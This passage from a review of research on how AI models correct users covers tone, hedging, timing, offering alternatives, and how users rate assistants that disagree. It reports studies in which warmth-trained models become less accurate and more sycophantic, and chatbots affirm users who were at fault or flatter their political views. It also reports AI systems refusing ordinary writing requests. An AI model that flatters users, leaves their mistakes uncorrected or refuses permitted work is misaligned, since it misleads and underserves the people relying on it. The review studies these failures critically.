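But these participants were bystanders, and watching a stranger be called an idiot in public is a much smaller face threat than being called one yourself. Few people have strong feelings about raw milk, either. The affirming replies may also have been too mild to test the effect of kindness, since participants found them no more civil than the neutral ones. Each group had only about 150 people, so the study could have missed a modest effect. If their answers had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the margin of error on the difference between two tones would be about a third of a point.

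### "Definitely not true" and "might not be true"

*You're Definitely Wrong, Maybe* (Martel, Mosleh and Rand, 2021) tested corrections on people who had made the mistake themselves. The researchers showed 2,228 Americans real and false headlines and asked which ones they would share on social media. The 1,589 who chose a false headline then imagined getting a public reply. The direct reply began "No way do I believe this article—it's definitely not true." The hedged reply began "I'm not sure about this article—it might not be true." Both then cited the fact-checking site Snopes. In the short version, Snopes said the headline was false; in the detailed version, it said the headline came from a website that makes up stories on purpose.

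Participants rated the hedged replies as less aggressive and more polite, by 0.30 and 0.19 points on seven-point scales (roughly 0.3 and 0.2 standard deviations). The two wordings differed by only about 0.04 standard deviations in how far participants said the reply had changed their view of the article's accuracy, with a margin of error from −0.06 to 0.14. Hedging had no significant effect on whether people would answer the reply. Outside raters judged people slightly more accepting of the correction in their answers to hedged replies, by about 0.1 standard deviations, but this difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

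The more detailed explanation made no significant difference to belief or acceptance either. Participants didn't find it more informative than the short one, which is unsurprising because it was only a few words longer.

Martel and colleagues found no evidence that this particular hedge affected what people said they believed, but they warn that this doesn't prove it had no effect. Still, the margin of error is narrow enough to rule out a large one.

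The hedge was mild, though, because only the opening sentence expressed doubt and the next one firmly stated what Snopes had found. A correction hedged throughout might do worse. "I'm not sure" is also both politer than "no way" and a weaker claim, so if the politeness helped and the doubt hurt, the two effects could have canceled out. Separating them would take a reply that is polite and certain, such as the softened version in the example with two shops.

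### Chatbots that object to a plan

The largest effects of tone come from an experiment in which a chatbot objected to what people planned to do. In Cox, Wester and van Berkel (2026), in *Polite But Boring?*, 158 Americans had short live exchanges with a chatbot, but they were playing assigned roles. For example, one role was someone with high blood pressure who has decided to eat better but now wants a large fast-food meal. Participants typed the plan they had been given, and GPT-4o wrote a reply of one or two sentences. Each person did this twice, in different scenarios, and always got the same one of three styles:

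- **Direct:** The chatbot told the user what they should not do and what they should do instead.
- **Polite:** It suggested the alternative gently, with phrases such as "you might consider".
- **Verbal leakage:** It pretended to let a criticism slip out before correcting itself. One reply began "Oh, watering with the hose, hmm I mean," and then suggested a watering can.

| Measure | Direct | Polite | Verbal leakage |
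|---|---|---|---|
| Anger (1 to 7) | 2.45 | 1.73 | 2.39 |
| Threat to freedom (1 to 7) | 2.75 | 2.00 | 2.83 |
| Surprise (1 to 7) | 2.26 | 1.87 | 2.52 |
| Persuasiveness (1 to 7) | 2.62 | 3.44 | 3.00 |
| Said they would change the plan | 11% | 33% | 22% |
| Said the reply had no effect on the plan | 52% | 27% | 40% |

The polite style made people feel the least angry and the least threatened, and they found it the most persuasive. Verbal leakage amused some participants and seemed more human to them, but it made people about as angry as the direct style did. The three styles didn't differ significantly in how much they made people stop and think.

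Participants' comments about the direct chatbot illustrate reactance. One wanted to stay up watching TV "just to spite the algorithm, even though I knew it was correct". Measured by belief alone, the correction would have counted as a success, even though the participant wanted to do the opposite.

The experiment doesn't isolate tone as well as the social media experiments do, because the polite replies often contained more information. In the published examples, the polite chatbot mentioned that public transportation would reduce the user's carbon footprint, while the direct chatbot gave orders without reasons. Some of the polite chatbot's advantage may therefore come from the reasons it gave. The direct chatbot was bossy as well as blunt, with replies such as "You should not buy a new larger television."

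Participants' stated intentions are also weak evidence about behavior, because they were describing what they would do about someone else's dinner or travel plans. The analysis of intentions also treated each person's two answers as coming from different people, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

### Chatbots that express empathy

Scripted chatbots make it easier to keep the facts the same while varying the tone. In *Using Chatbots to Correct COVID-19 Misinformation*, Gong (2022) tested one on 791 unvaccinated Americans in the fall of 2021. After reading a claim that mRNA vaccines might alter human DNA, they asked the chatbot whether it was true. The basic and empathetic versions gave the same explanation, but the empathetic one added lines such as "I understand your worries."

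Participants rated the empathetic chatbot 1.23 points higher for empathy on a seven-point scale. Higher empathy ratings were related to a larger increase in willingness to get vaccinated, but not significantly related to how much participants' false beliefs changed. Gong therefore recommends an empathetic tone for changing behavior.

The results don't fully support the recommendation. People who were already warming to the vaccine may have liked the chatbot more and so rated it as more empathetic. The better comparison is between the people randomly assigned to each version. By a rough calculation from the thesis's coefficients, the empathetic chatbot raised willingness to get vaccinated by only about 0.04 points more than the basic one on a seven-point scale. An unexplained negative effect, which may be due to chance, almost canceled the gain linked to perceived empathy.

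The sample also left out some of the people most likely to resist. Gong excluded 364 of the 1,155 people recruited, mostly because they had strayed from the instructions during the chat. Some had typed comments such as "This sounds like propaganda". The scripted chatbot couldn't handle such remarks, as a real assistant would have to.

Wang and Tanes-Ehle (2022), in *Examining the Effects of Conversational Chatbots on Changing Conspiracy Beliefs about Science*, compared more and less empathetic chatbots with a written article. The 189 participants believed or were unsure about a conspiracy theory about COVID-19 or climate change. On seven-point scales, the more empathetic chatbot lowered belief by 0.18 points for COVID-19 and 0.43 for climate change, compared with 0.03 and 0.29 for the less empathetic one. Only 30 to 38 people talked to each chatbot about each topic, so these differences could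 easily be due to chance.

One result did reach statistical significance. Among people comfortable with ambiguity, the more empathetic chatbot changed beliefs about climate change more than the article did. But this pattern didn't appear for COVID-19, and the climate part of the study had only 88 people, so the result should be replicated before anyone uses it to design a chatbot.

### Conceding a point and asking for opinions

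Another way to soften a correction is to concede what is right about the view being corrected, which researchers call a two-sided correction. For the user with two shops, the AI could say, "A plain average would be right if you wanted each shop to count equally, but for the overall rate you need to pool the visitors."

*Harnessing AI to Address Misinformation on Cultivated Meat* (Ou, Ho and Wijaya) tested one-sided and two-sided corrections about meat grown from animal cells. People found the two-sided corrections more credible from a chatbot presented as an expert than from one with few signs of expertise. Perhaps people take a concession as a sign of fairness from an expert but of uncertainty from anyone else. Both chatbots in this comparison gave two-sided corrections, so the result isn't evidence that two-sided corrections work better than one-sided ones.

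A chatbot can also ask what the user thinks before disagreeing. *Neural Generation Meets Real People* (Chi, Paranjape and colleagues, 2022) describes Chirpy Cardinal, a social chatbot that its developers entered in an Amazon competition. It asked users for their opinions and responded with its own, taken from Twitter, occasionally disagreeing to keep users interested. Users rated conversations 3.58 out of 5 on average, so they evidently tolerated a chatbot that sometimes disagreed with them. But the rating covers the whole conversation, and disagreeing about taste isn't correcting a mistake. Chi and colleagues didn't measure whether anyone changed their mind.

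### Does tone change feelings more than beliefs?

These experiments suggest that tone changes how people feel about the corrector more reliably than it changes what they believe. In the raw milk experiment, rude corrections raised perceived incivility by 1.27 points compared with neutral ones and changed belief by 0.04. The hedged replies about headlines and the empathetic vaccine chatbot show a similar gap between feelings and belief.

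Part of this gap comes from the choice of questions. Asking people whether "don't be stupid" was uncivil does little more than check that they read it. Belief depends on many other things, such as what the person already knew and how good the evidence is, so a small change in wording is likely to affect it less. It is fair to conclude that these changes of tone had little effect on belief, but not that people's feelings are easy to change.

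The experiments also made people read the correction. Bode and colleagues, for example, kept participants on the page for at least 15 seconds. Outside an experiment, an insulted user may close the window before reaching the evidence, and a user who finds an assistant pleasant may come back and be corrected again. Tone could influence beliefs in both ways without the experiments detecting it.

Two of the studies don't fit the pattern well. In Wang and Tanes-Ehle's experiment, empathy had no detectable effect on belief, but it didn't make the chatbot significantly more likable or credible either. The study was probably too small, or its empathetic lines too weak, to test the pattern.

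The experiment by Cox and colleagues is a more serious exception, because tone changed how persuasive people found the message and what they said they would do. The most likely reason is that the chatbot was correcting plans. People can choose what to have for dinner, so an order not to eat something threatens their freedom in a way that a correction about whether vaccines alter DNA does not. Tone may therefore matter more when an assistant tells users what to do than when it tells them what is true. A good test would randomly vary the tone of both kinds of correction while giving the same reasons in every version.

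Bluntness doesn't appear to help much either. Sounding certain was associated with persuasion in the quiz experiment, but "definitely not true" changed beliefs no more than "might not be true" did. When an assistant corrects a fact, the choice between neutral and kind wording can depend mostly on how it ought to treat people.

### When a soft correction goes unnoticed

A hedged correction can fail because the user doesn't recognize it as a correction. Some participants in the component experiment thought the AI had agreed with them. "20% might not be quite right" is consistent with 20% being right, so a user who trusts their own method has an excuse to keep that figure. They may also take "closer to 25%" to mean that the difference is too small to matter.

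It is unknown how often hedging causes users to miss a correction. Martel and colleagues asked people how they felt about a message, as did Cox and colleagues, but neither group asked whether people had understood that the message was correcting them. Adding that question would be easy and would distinguish users who reject a correction from users who miss it.

Polite corrections may also be easier to forget. One participant who got the polite style in the experiment on plans wrote, "The response was mild and I would probably just forget about it." Others found it bland or scripted. Nobody tested participants' memory later, so it's unclear whether people do forget polite corrections sooner.

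Letting users decline an explanation also has a drawback, because some stop before they have seen all the evidence. Two of Gong's vaccine chatbots gave a short answer and then asked whether the person wanted to know more. Of the 503 people offered more, 181 declined. Their false beliefs fell by roughly half a point less than those of people who got the whole explanation from the basic chatbot. Some of the 181 were probably less open to the correction to begin with, so the missing information may not account for the whole difference.

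Softening without hedging avoids most of these problems. The affirming replies about raw milk, for instance, still said "this isn't true".

### Models trained to be warm

Adding a kind phrase to a finished correction does not change the facts, but training a model to be warm is riskier because the model may stop making the correction. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested this on five models, including GPT-4o and two sizes of Llama. They had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies to be warmer without changing their content, then trained the models on the rewritten replies.

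The warm models' error rate on factual and medical questions was on average 7.43 percentage points higher than the original models'. The paper's abstract gives the increase as 10 to 30 points, which is more than the average increase on any of the four tests (4.9 to 8.6 points).

The warm models made more errors than the originals, and the gap grew to 11 points when users stated a false belief, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London." The gap was 11.9 points when users said they were sad. A warm model is therefore most likely to leave a mistake uncorrected when the user already believes it or seems upset.

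To check that warmth was responsible, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style. These models did about as well as the originals, or better. Instructing a model to be warm, with no extra training, also tended to reduce accuracy, but the drop was smaller and less consistent.

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (October 2026) argued in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* that much of the accuracy lost by models trained to be warm comes from the extra training, not the warmth. Because a cold style isn't neutral, they trained three small models for comparison on similar conversations in their original tone. These models often lost as much accuracy as warm ones. For example, a small DeepSeek model's score on math problems fell from 82% to 55% after training on the original replies and to 59% after training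 on warm ones.

This is a good reason to doubt the exact size of the warmth effect, but it doesn't account for the whole effect. Shi and colleagues used nearly ten times as many conversations and only small models, and extra training may damage small models more easily. If training alone were the problem, the cold versions of the larger models should have got worse too, but they mostly didn't.

Another of their experiments also suggests that warmth can do harm. They trained the same small models on examples that resembled the test questions, using either a warm tone throughout or a tone suited to the subject, such as a firm one for resisting sycophancy. On a test of whether models stay honest under pressure, the warm tone lowered all three scores, by 9 to 23 percentage points. The suited tone did better in every case, raising one score by 20 points and lowering the others by 6 and 8. So warmth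 on every subject probably does make models less reliable, though the size of the effect varies a lot between models. Newer models, whose developers may train for warmth and accuracy together, have overtaken all of the ones in both papers.

An assistant may reduce this problem by being warm only where it helps. Shi and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini eight different instructions about tone. Telling it to be warm everywhere cut its score on trivia questions from 73% to 62%. Telling it to be warm about emotional matters and direct about factual ones produced the highest trivia score of the eight. But even with the best of these instructions, it sided with the user 89% of the time on a test of sycophancy, so changing an assistant's tone won't by itself make it disagree with people who are wrong.

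## When to correct, and whether to offer an alternative

There is little direct evidence about when an AI assistant should correct a user. No published trial seems to have compared a chatbot that corrects people before doing what they asked with one that does the task first and corrects them afterward. The closest findings come from studies of fact-checks on news headlines, unrequested help for programmers, and warnings to people assembling blocks and puzzles. The evidence about whether to offer an alternative is stronger, but most of it comes from written stories, not conversations with an AI.

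### Fact-checks before, during and after a headline

*Timing matters when correcting fake news* (Brashier, Pennycook and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments in which 2,683 people rated the accuracy of 18 true and 18 false headlines. Some participants saw a "true" or "false" tag just before each headline, some saw it alongside the headline, and some saw it just after giving their rating. A control group saw no tags. A week later, everyone rated the same headlines again without tags.

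Tags shown after a headline reduced misclassification by 25.3% compared with the control group, and tags shown alongside it by 8.6%. Tags shown before the headline increased misclassification by 6.6% in the first experiment and reduced it by 5.7% in the second. Brashier and colleagues think a tag shown afterward works as feedback, because someone who has just judged a headline to be true is surprised to learn that it's false, and surprise makes the correction easier to remember.

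These percentages combine true and false headlines, and the advantage of showing tags after reading was clearest for the true ones. For false headlines, tags shown during and after reading lowered belief by similar amounts, and only tags shown before reading were clearly less effective. An assistant's correction resembles a "false" tag, so the experiments are weaker evidence for waiting than they appear from the 25.3% figure.

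Grady, Ditto and Loftus (2021), in *Nevertheless, partisanship persisted*, didn't find that early warnings did worse. Their participants saw 15 headlines, three of them made up, and rated most of them again two weeks later. By then, people warned before they saw the false political headlines believed them about as much as people warned afterward, and slightly less than people who saw the warning alongside them. The early warning hid the headline until the reader clicked to acknowledge it, which may have made the warning more memorable than a small tag. None of the warnings seems to have worked well for long, since participants ended up believing an average of 1.36 of the three false stories.

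*Investigating the role of source and source trust in prebunks and debunks*, a more recent experiment in four European countries, found that late corrections worked slightly better on some measures. But the early and late corrections differed in content as well as timing, so either could explain the result.

These results are also hard to apply to assistants. In the headline experiments, "before" means before the person has seen the false claim. A user who asks an assistant to average 10% and 30% already believes in the method, so the correction comes after the belief wherever it appears in the reply. The user with two shops has also predicted the answer, 20%. If corrections stick better once people have committed to an answer, this user has already committed, so writing out the wrong figure first would not help.

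### Interrupting programmers

In *Assistance or Disruption?*, Pu, Xia and colleagues (2025) studied whether an AI programming partner based on GPT-4 should interrupt someone's work. Eighteen computer science students each wrote three small programs, one with a version of the AI that only answered requests and two with versions that also stepped in unprompted.

The AI intervened 398 times. Students took up 53.3% of these interventions, for example by replying or using the suggested code, and ignored or didn't notice 34.7%. The remaining 12.1% disrupted their work, meaning a student stopped to look at the help, found it useless, and dismissed or undid it.

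The best times to intervene were generally between tasks. Students took up 73% of the interventions that came after they changed several lines at once, usually by pasting in code, and 67% of those that came after they ran the program. Intervening after a student had been idle for 30 seconds worked badly, because students who stop typing are often thinking hard. Even when the timing was good, such as when students had just finished a block of code, they ignored about half of the AI's messages, many of which just acknowledged the code and asked if the student needed more help.

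Debugging made up 26% of the students' interactions with the AI but only 7% of the disruptions. Someone whose program has just failed already knows something is wrong, so they probably welcome an explanation of the mistake.

These figures cover every kind of help, including offers to write documentation, so they don't show how people react to corrections in particular. Students also didn't necessarily benefit from the help they used. They took about as long to finish with all three versions and rated the two proactive ones as much more disruptive (4.6 and 3.8 out of 7, compared with 1.6 for the third).

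Still, the results suggest that an AI system should object right after the user sends a request. The user has finished one step and is waiting for the next, so an objection interrupts little. An objection ten minutes later, when the user has moved on to something else, is likely to disrupt their work more.

### Warnings before and after a physical mistake

In two studies of physical assembly, people made fewer mistakes when warned before an error than after it. *TRAFA* (Mokhtar, Doorenbos and colleagues, 2026) showed a sequence of seven colors for one second to 20 people, who then tried to stack toy blocks in that order. A camera tracked their hands, and a model predicted their movements about a second ahead. In some trials a warning came before a wrong block reached the stack, and in others it came just after. People succeeded in 65% of trials with early warnings, 15% with late warnings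 and 12.5% with none.

The gap between 65% and 15% exaggerates the benefit of early warnings. A trial counted as a failure if the person placed even one wrong block, including a block they removed right away, so a late warning could never prevent a failure. A less strict measure counts the changes needed to turn the sequence of blocks a person placed into the right one. This averaged 0.74 with early warnings, 2.06 with late ones and 2.70 with none. Early warnings still did much better, but they didn't save time. Trials took about 47 seconds with either kind of warning and 33 seconds without any.

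The same team then tested a task with no fixed order. In *TanCRAFT* (Mokhtar, Doorenbos and colleagues, 2026), another 20 people arranged seven flat pieces into the shape of an animal. They averaged 0.90 mistakes with early warnings, 1.95 with late ones and 4.90 with none. The early system also gave more warnings here, 2.75 per puzzle compared with 1.20 for the late one, so some of its advantage may come from warning more often.

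Many of the early warnings were probably false alarms. When the researchers ran the system on recordings of people who had received no early warnings, only 45% of its warnings came before a real mistake. Even so, participants didn't report a higher workload with early warnings than with late ones.

Mistakes in the block-stacking task differ from false beliefs. The participants wanted to follow the displayed sequence but forgot or misremembered it. The user with two shops is carrying out their plan correctly, but the plan is wrong. A warning alone can stop a slip, but someone who trusts a mistaken method also needs a reason to change it.

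### A simple rule for interrupting

The puzzle study suggests that a warning can be worthwhile even if it is wrong more than half the time, provided that it costs little and mistakes cost a lot. A simple rule makes this trade-off explicit. It is an illustration, not a finding from these studies. An assistant should object before starting the task when:

p × (rework saved) > cost of interrupting

Here p is the chance that the user is wrong. The rework saved is the extra time the user would lose by learning of the mistake after the task instead of before it. If interrupting takes 1 minute and catching a mistake would save 20 minutes of rework, the assistant should interrupt whenever p is above 5% (1/20). If it would save only 2 minutes, the threshold is 50%.

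The decision for the user with two shops depends on what they want. If they only want the rate, and replacing a wrong figure would take them half a minute, a one-minute discussion would take more time than it saves, even if the user is certainly wrong. In that case, the assistant should give 25% and the reason in its first reply.

Now suppose the user wants a full sales plan for next year based on the 20% figure, and revising it later would take 20 minutes. The assistant should check first, even if it thinks there is a three in four chance that the user wants each shop to count equally. Checking takes 1 minute and saves an average of 5, since there is a one in four chance of a mistake that would take 20 minutes to fix (0.25 × 20).

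An AI can redo most of its own work quickly, so the user's rework usually matters more. The user may have to reread the plan, fix the slides that quote it and tell colleagues who have already seen it that it has changed.

The rule leaves out the risk that the user misses a late correction. Suppose the assistant gives the 20% figure with a correction underneath, one user in ten copies the figure without reading the correction, and the error takes an hour to fix. Objecting first then saves another 6 minutes on average when the user is wrong (0.1 × 60). Even for the small request, the threshold falls to about 15% (1/6.5). But the assistant can avoid most of this risk by putting the right figure first, without interrupting the user.

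The rule also treats each interruption separately. Mokhtar and colleagues cite research showing that false alarms can make people less likely to act on later warnings. An assistant that objects whenever there is a 5% chance of a mistake would be wrong 19 times out of 20, and its users might stop reading its objections. Interrupting therefore does more harm than taking up a minute of the user's time, especially if people use the assistant every day.

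### Why a bare denial leaves a gap

A correction can either deny the mistaken claim or replace it with an alternative. Johnson and Seifert (1993), in *Correcting Causal Explanations in Memory*, compared the two in an experiment with 81 students, who read short reports about a warehouse fire. Most of them read that someone had carelessly stored oil paint and gas cylinders in a closet. Some of these students later read that the closet had actually been empty. The researchers then asked questions such as what could have caused the explosions, and counted the answers that relied on the paint and gas.

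| What students read | Answers relying on paint and gas | Direct mentions of paint and gas |
|---|---|---|
| Paint and gas, with no correction | 4.32 | 3.47 |
| Paint and gas, then a bare denial | 4.14 | 3.71 |
| Paint and gas, then a denial and evidence of arson | 2.60 | 3.25 |
| Evidence of arson only | 2.10 | 0.29 |

The bare denial made almost no difference, although 95% of the students who read it remembered it. A report of gasoline-soaked rags, which suggested arson, made students much less likely to blame the fire on the paint and gas. But they still mentioned those materials directly almost as often, so the alternative explanation didn't remove the false information from their thinking.

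The usual explanation is that people build a mental model of an event, and a denial leaves a gap in it. Without the paint and gas, their model has no cause for the fire. *Exploring factors that mitigate the continued influence of misinformation* describes the view that readers prefer a complete story with a false part to one with a gap. An earlier experiment by Johnson and Seifert supports this. When the reports mentioned paint and gas only as goods sold in a store across the street, most students remembered them but rarely used them to explain the fire.

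Johnson and Seifert's better-known paper on this "continued influence effect" followed in 1994, and researchers have since found the effect with many other stories. *The continued influence effect and situation models* describes one in which a waterworks shuts down after fish die. Readers keep blaming a company for dumping chemicals even after learning that there is no evidence against it. *Exploring factors that mitigate the continued influence of misinformation* reports that two meta-analyses have confirmed that corrections work better with an alternative, but the alternative seldom removes the effect completely.

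Restating the mistake while correcting it also seems to help. In *Real-time processing of misinformation and its correction*, a study of readers' eye movements, people relied less on false information when the correction explicitly reminded them of it, and they remembered the correction better.

The 25% figure gives the user with two shops the right number for the slide, but only the explanation that shop B had more visitors replaces the idea that led to the mistake. The explanation is therefore the part most likely to help the user next month. A good correction can name the mistake, explain it and give the right figure in a sentence or two.

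A bare denial isn't always useless, since an AI's flat statement slightly lowered belief in the election fraud trial.

Offering an alternative also carries the risk that people will accept it because it fills the gap left by the correction, whether or not it's true. Students who read a single report about the rags gave almost as many answers involving arson (4.00) as those who had never heard of the paint and gas (4.33). An assistant that knows a claim is false but doesn't know what is true should say so instead of inventing a plausible cause.

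### Declining a request and suggesting something else

Researchers have mostly tested the effect of offering alternatives in conversations where an AI refuses a request. A refusal differs from a correction because the user may not have made a mistake, but either one leaves the user with nothing to use if the AI doesn't offer an alternative.

*As an AI language model, I cannot* (Wester, Schrills and colleagues, 2024) compared four ways for a language model to decline a request. Brief, unexplained denials frustrated people most, and people appreciated denials that steered them toward something else. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues), 480 people judged replies to potentially harmful requests. Of the refusals, they responded best to partial compliance, in which the AI gave general information but left out the details needed to act on it.

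An assistant can do something similar when a mistaken request leaves it without enough information for a full answer. Suppose the user with two shops had given only the two percentages. The assistant couldn't work out the overall rate, but it could say that the rate must lie between 10% and 30% and that it needs the visitor numbers to give a more precise figure.

Explaining why an AI can't answer satisfies people less than giving them an answer. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 599 people rate a series of 18 AI replies, which included correct answers, wrong answers and, for most participants, refusals. People were most satisfied with correct answers, then wrong answers, then refusals, even though they rated wrong answers as less accurate than correct ones. Giving a reason, such as conflicting information, made refusals more satisfying when they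 were rare but not when they were frequent.

If people react to bare corrections as participants did to the refusals in this experiment, they may prefer an assistant that goes along with their mistake to one that only points it out. But those refusals gave participants no information about their question, while people learn from even a bare correction that something is wrong.

### Asking before objecting

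An assistant can also ask a question before it objects. It could ask the user with two shops, "Do you want each shop to count equally, or each visitor?" If the user wants the shops to count equally, 20% is right and the assistant has avoided a mistaken correction. If they want each visitor to count equally, their answer is a first step toward seeing the problem themselves.

Evidence on how people react to such questions is weak. In *Beyond Compliance*, Qin, Fan and Zhu (2026) asked 22 creative writers about an AI that refused ordinary requests, such as writing the start of a story. The AI either refused at once or first asked why the writer wanted its help. In an earlier session with eight other writers, one said a question would make the refusal "gentler", and another said it could help them "reflect". In the main study, reactions to the refusals varied with the stage of the work, the writer's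 beliefs about writing and the role they wanted the AI to play.

The study relied on what writers said about the refusals and didn't measure whether the questions changed their minds. The AI also refused no matter how the writer answered. People who notice that their answer makes no difference may find the question more annoying than a plain objection.

A question is most useful when the answer could change what the assistant does next. If the user has already said they want total sales divided by total visitors, the assistant has nothing left to clarify. Asking "Are you sure you want to average these?" would then be a hedged correction, and a user who trusts their method can answer yes.

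## How users rate assistants that disagree with them

People usually give lower ratings to an assistant that disagrees with them than to one that agrees. The evidence comes from experiments in which researchers randomly assign people to one kind of assistant or the other, ask what they thought of it, and measure an outcome such as whether they changed their minds. Most of these experiments concern political opinions or personal conflicts, where it is often unclear who is right, so the assistant's disagreement is not always a correction.

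### Four versions of one assistant

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini that differed only in their instructions:

- **Objective:** It had to put accuracy first, point out flawed reasoning even when nobody asked, and keep its position unless the user gave a new reason to change it. It also had to be "direct and respectful, not combative" and skip unnecessary praise.
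- **Baseline:** It had no extra instructions.
- **Soft-sycophantic:** It had to agree first, raise any concerns gently, and move toward the user's view if the user objected.
- **Hard-sycophantic:** It could never say that the user was wrong.

All four versions scored 53% to 54% on ordinary knowledge questions. The researchers then tested them on questions about common misconceptions while a simulated user repeatedly argued for another answer. The first column of results below shows how often each version still gave the right answer at the end. The other columns come from two studies with real people.

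| Version | Accuracy under pressure | Discussions after which opinion changed | Discussions after which confidence fell | Average gain in email score (0 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | 36.1% | 13.9% | 0.34 |
| Baseline | 59.6% | 37.7% | 3.6% | 0.29 |
| Soft-sycophantic | 44.7% | 35.7% | 7.0% | 0.32 |
| Hard-sycophantic | 8.7% | 38.9% | 9.7% | 0.24 |

In the first study, 200 Americans each used one version to discuss three proposals: stronger content moderation on social media, a four-day workweek and a ban on single-use plastics. Participants rated the objective version 0.78 points lower than the baseline on respect, 0.64 lower on satisfaction and 0.52 lower on trust, all on five-point scales. The margin of error was about a quarter of a point for each.

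Participants rated the objective version somewhat favorably. Its average ratings ran from 3.66 for respect to 3.76 for satisfaction, where 3 is neutral and 4 means agreeing with a statement such as "Overall, I am satisfied with this conversation."

The two sycophantic versions didn't get significantly better ratings than the baseline, perhaps because the baseline was already so agreeable. On one test with two possible answers, it agreed with the user's stated view 71.7% of the time, compared with 54.8% for the objective version.

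Although the ratings were lower, no difference was detected in how often people changed their opinions. People were more likely to lose confidence after talking with the objective version than with the baseline, but the overall difference between the four versions narrowly missed significance after a correction for multiple tests. People may have lost confidence because the assistant exposed a weak argument, or only because it made them uneasy.

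In the second study, 198 other people each wrote two emails, one about receiving the wrong headphones and one about noisy neighbors. They asked their assigned version for feedback at least twice, then revised the emails themselves. An AI grader scored the drafts and was not given the version that had provided the feedback. Scores rose by 0.30 points on average, with no detectable difference in final quality between versions.

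The four versions may not have been equally useful. The margin of error on the difference between the objective version and the baseline was about 0.15 points, half the average improvement. Nearly two-thirds of the participants rated their English as advanced, so many of them may have had little to gain from feedback on a simple complaint.

Naveed and Fain call their result an "accuracy–approval gap", but they measured accuracy in conversations with a simulated user and approval in discussions of policies that have no agreed right answer. No participant compared a correct objection from one version with a false answer from another, so the study doesn't show that people prefer false answers.

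Naveed and Fain also point out that they didn't vary tone and disagreement separately. The objective version challenged people more, but it also praised them less and had instructions to be brief. Any of these differences could have lowered its ratings.

### Advice about personal conflicts

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), published in *Science*, shows the potential harm from agreement more clearly. The researchers first gave 11 AI models 2,000 posts from a Reddit community where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Other users had judged every one of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models affirmed the poster's actions in 51% of cases on average.

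The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the first two, participants imagined being the person at fault in one of four disputes taken from that community, then read a reply that either affirmed their behavior or disapproved of it. In the third, participants recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it for eight rounds with a model instructed to affirm or disapprove.

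The table shows how much the affirming replies raised or lowered people's answers compared with the disapproving ones, in points on seven-point scales.

| Experiment | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship | Rated quality of the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, varying style (804 people) | +2.07 | −1.34 | +0.64 |
| Imagined dispute, varying the supposed author (801 people) | +1.55 | −1.04 | +0.90 |
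| Real conflict, live chat (800 people) | +1.03 | −0.49 | +0.46 |

Willingness to repair the relationship included willingness to apologize, take steps to improve the situation and change one's own behavior. People who had received disapproving replies were also more likely to apologize or admit fault in letters to the other person in the dispute (75%, compared with 50% of those who had received affirming replies).

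People trusted the affirming model more and were about 13% more willing to return to it, even though it made them less likely to apologize. If its developer looked only at these ratings, it would seem to be the better product.

The first experiment also varied whether the reply sounded warm and human or neutral and machine-like. Tone had no significant effect on how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends, and it didn't change the effect of affirmation on either. In the second experiment, people gave higher ratings to replies they thought a person had written, but the human label didn't change how the replies affected their judgment. So people can rate a reply lower because they think an AI wrote it and still be influenced by it.

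The experiments had no neutral reply because people tended to read neutral replies as approval. It is therefore unclear how much of each difference came from affirmation making people feel more justified and how much from disapproval making them doubt themselves. In the live chats, nobody independently judged who was at fault, so some of the people who resisted apologizing may have been right.

### Political arguments

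In politics, disagreement can also make an assistant seem biased. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people. According to Hedrih's article *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are “better than average”* (2026), the first was about gun control and the second about abortion, immigration and universal healthcare. Participants talked with a chatbot that affirmed their view, one that questioned it, or one with no special instructions. A control group talked about cats and dogs.

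Talking with the affirming chatbots made people's views more extreme and more certain, while talking with the questioning chatbots had the opposite effect. People preferred the affirming chatbots and chose to interact with them. They also saw these chatbots as unbiased and the questioning ones as highly biased, although the affirming chatbots were told to side with the user and the questioning ones to side against.

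A user may conclude that an assistant is biased simply because it disagrees with them, then discount its evidence. This could make political corrections harder to accept, since a warning that an AI was biased made it less persuasive in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment.

Rathje and colleagues' third experiment separated facts from validation. Some affirming chatbots gave facts that supported the user's view, while others only validated it. Some questioning chatbots gave facts, while others only disagreed. One-sided facts accounted for most of the change in people's views, and validation accounted for most of their enjoyment. This suggests that what makes a conversation pleasant may be partly separate from what makes it persuasive.

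Shared opinions also seem to affect ratings more than a matching personality does. In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (Eder, Lechner and Jakesch, 2025), 1,000 people talked with assistants instructed to take on particular opinions and personality traits. People rated the assistants that shared their opinions as more trustworthy, competent and warm, while matching their personality had little or no effect. The competence rating is the most revealing, because agreeing with a user doesn't make an assistant more competent.

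### Choosing between three assistants

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people discussed a personal problem with three unlabeled versions of GPT-4o. One affirmed their views, one challenged them, and one presented several perspectives without taking a side. All three had the same instructions about tone.

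When asked which version they would most want to keep talking to, 54.6% of people chose the affirming one. The reported test statistic implies that the other two got about 25% and 20%, so at least one person in five preferred the challenging one. People who chose the affirming version were more likely to say it understood them best, but no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice. Those who chose the challenging version were more likely than those who chose the affirming one to praise its objectivity.

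The preference persisted in another of the studies, which lasted three weeks. It assigned 1,364 people to one of the three versions or to a group with no AI, and those with an AI discussed personal problems with it up to 12 times. People given the affirming version consistently found it more helpful than the other groups found theirs, and felt better after talking to it. But by the end, they were slightly less satisfied with their real-life social interactions than people who had talked to the neutral version (5.51 compared with 5.70 out of 7).

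Ibrahim and colleagues chose topics where the user was doing or considering something possibly unwise, such as neglecting sleep or refusing to help someone. Affirming the user could therefore do harm, although they didn't determine the right decision in each case.

### When flattery lowers trust

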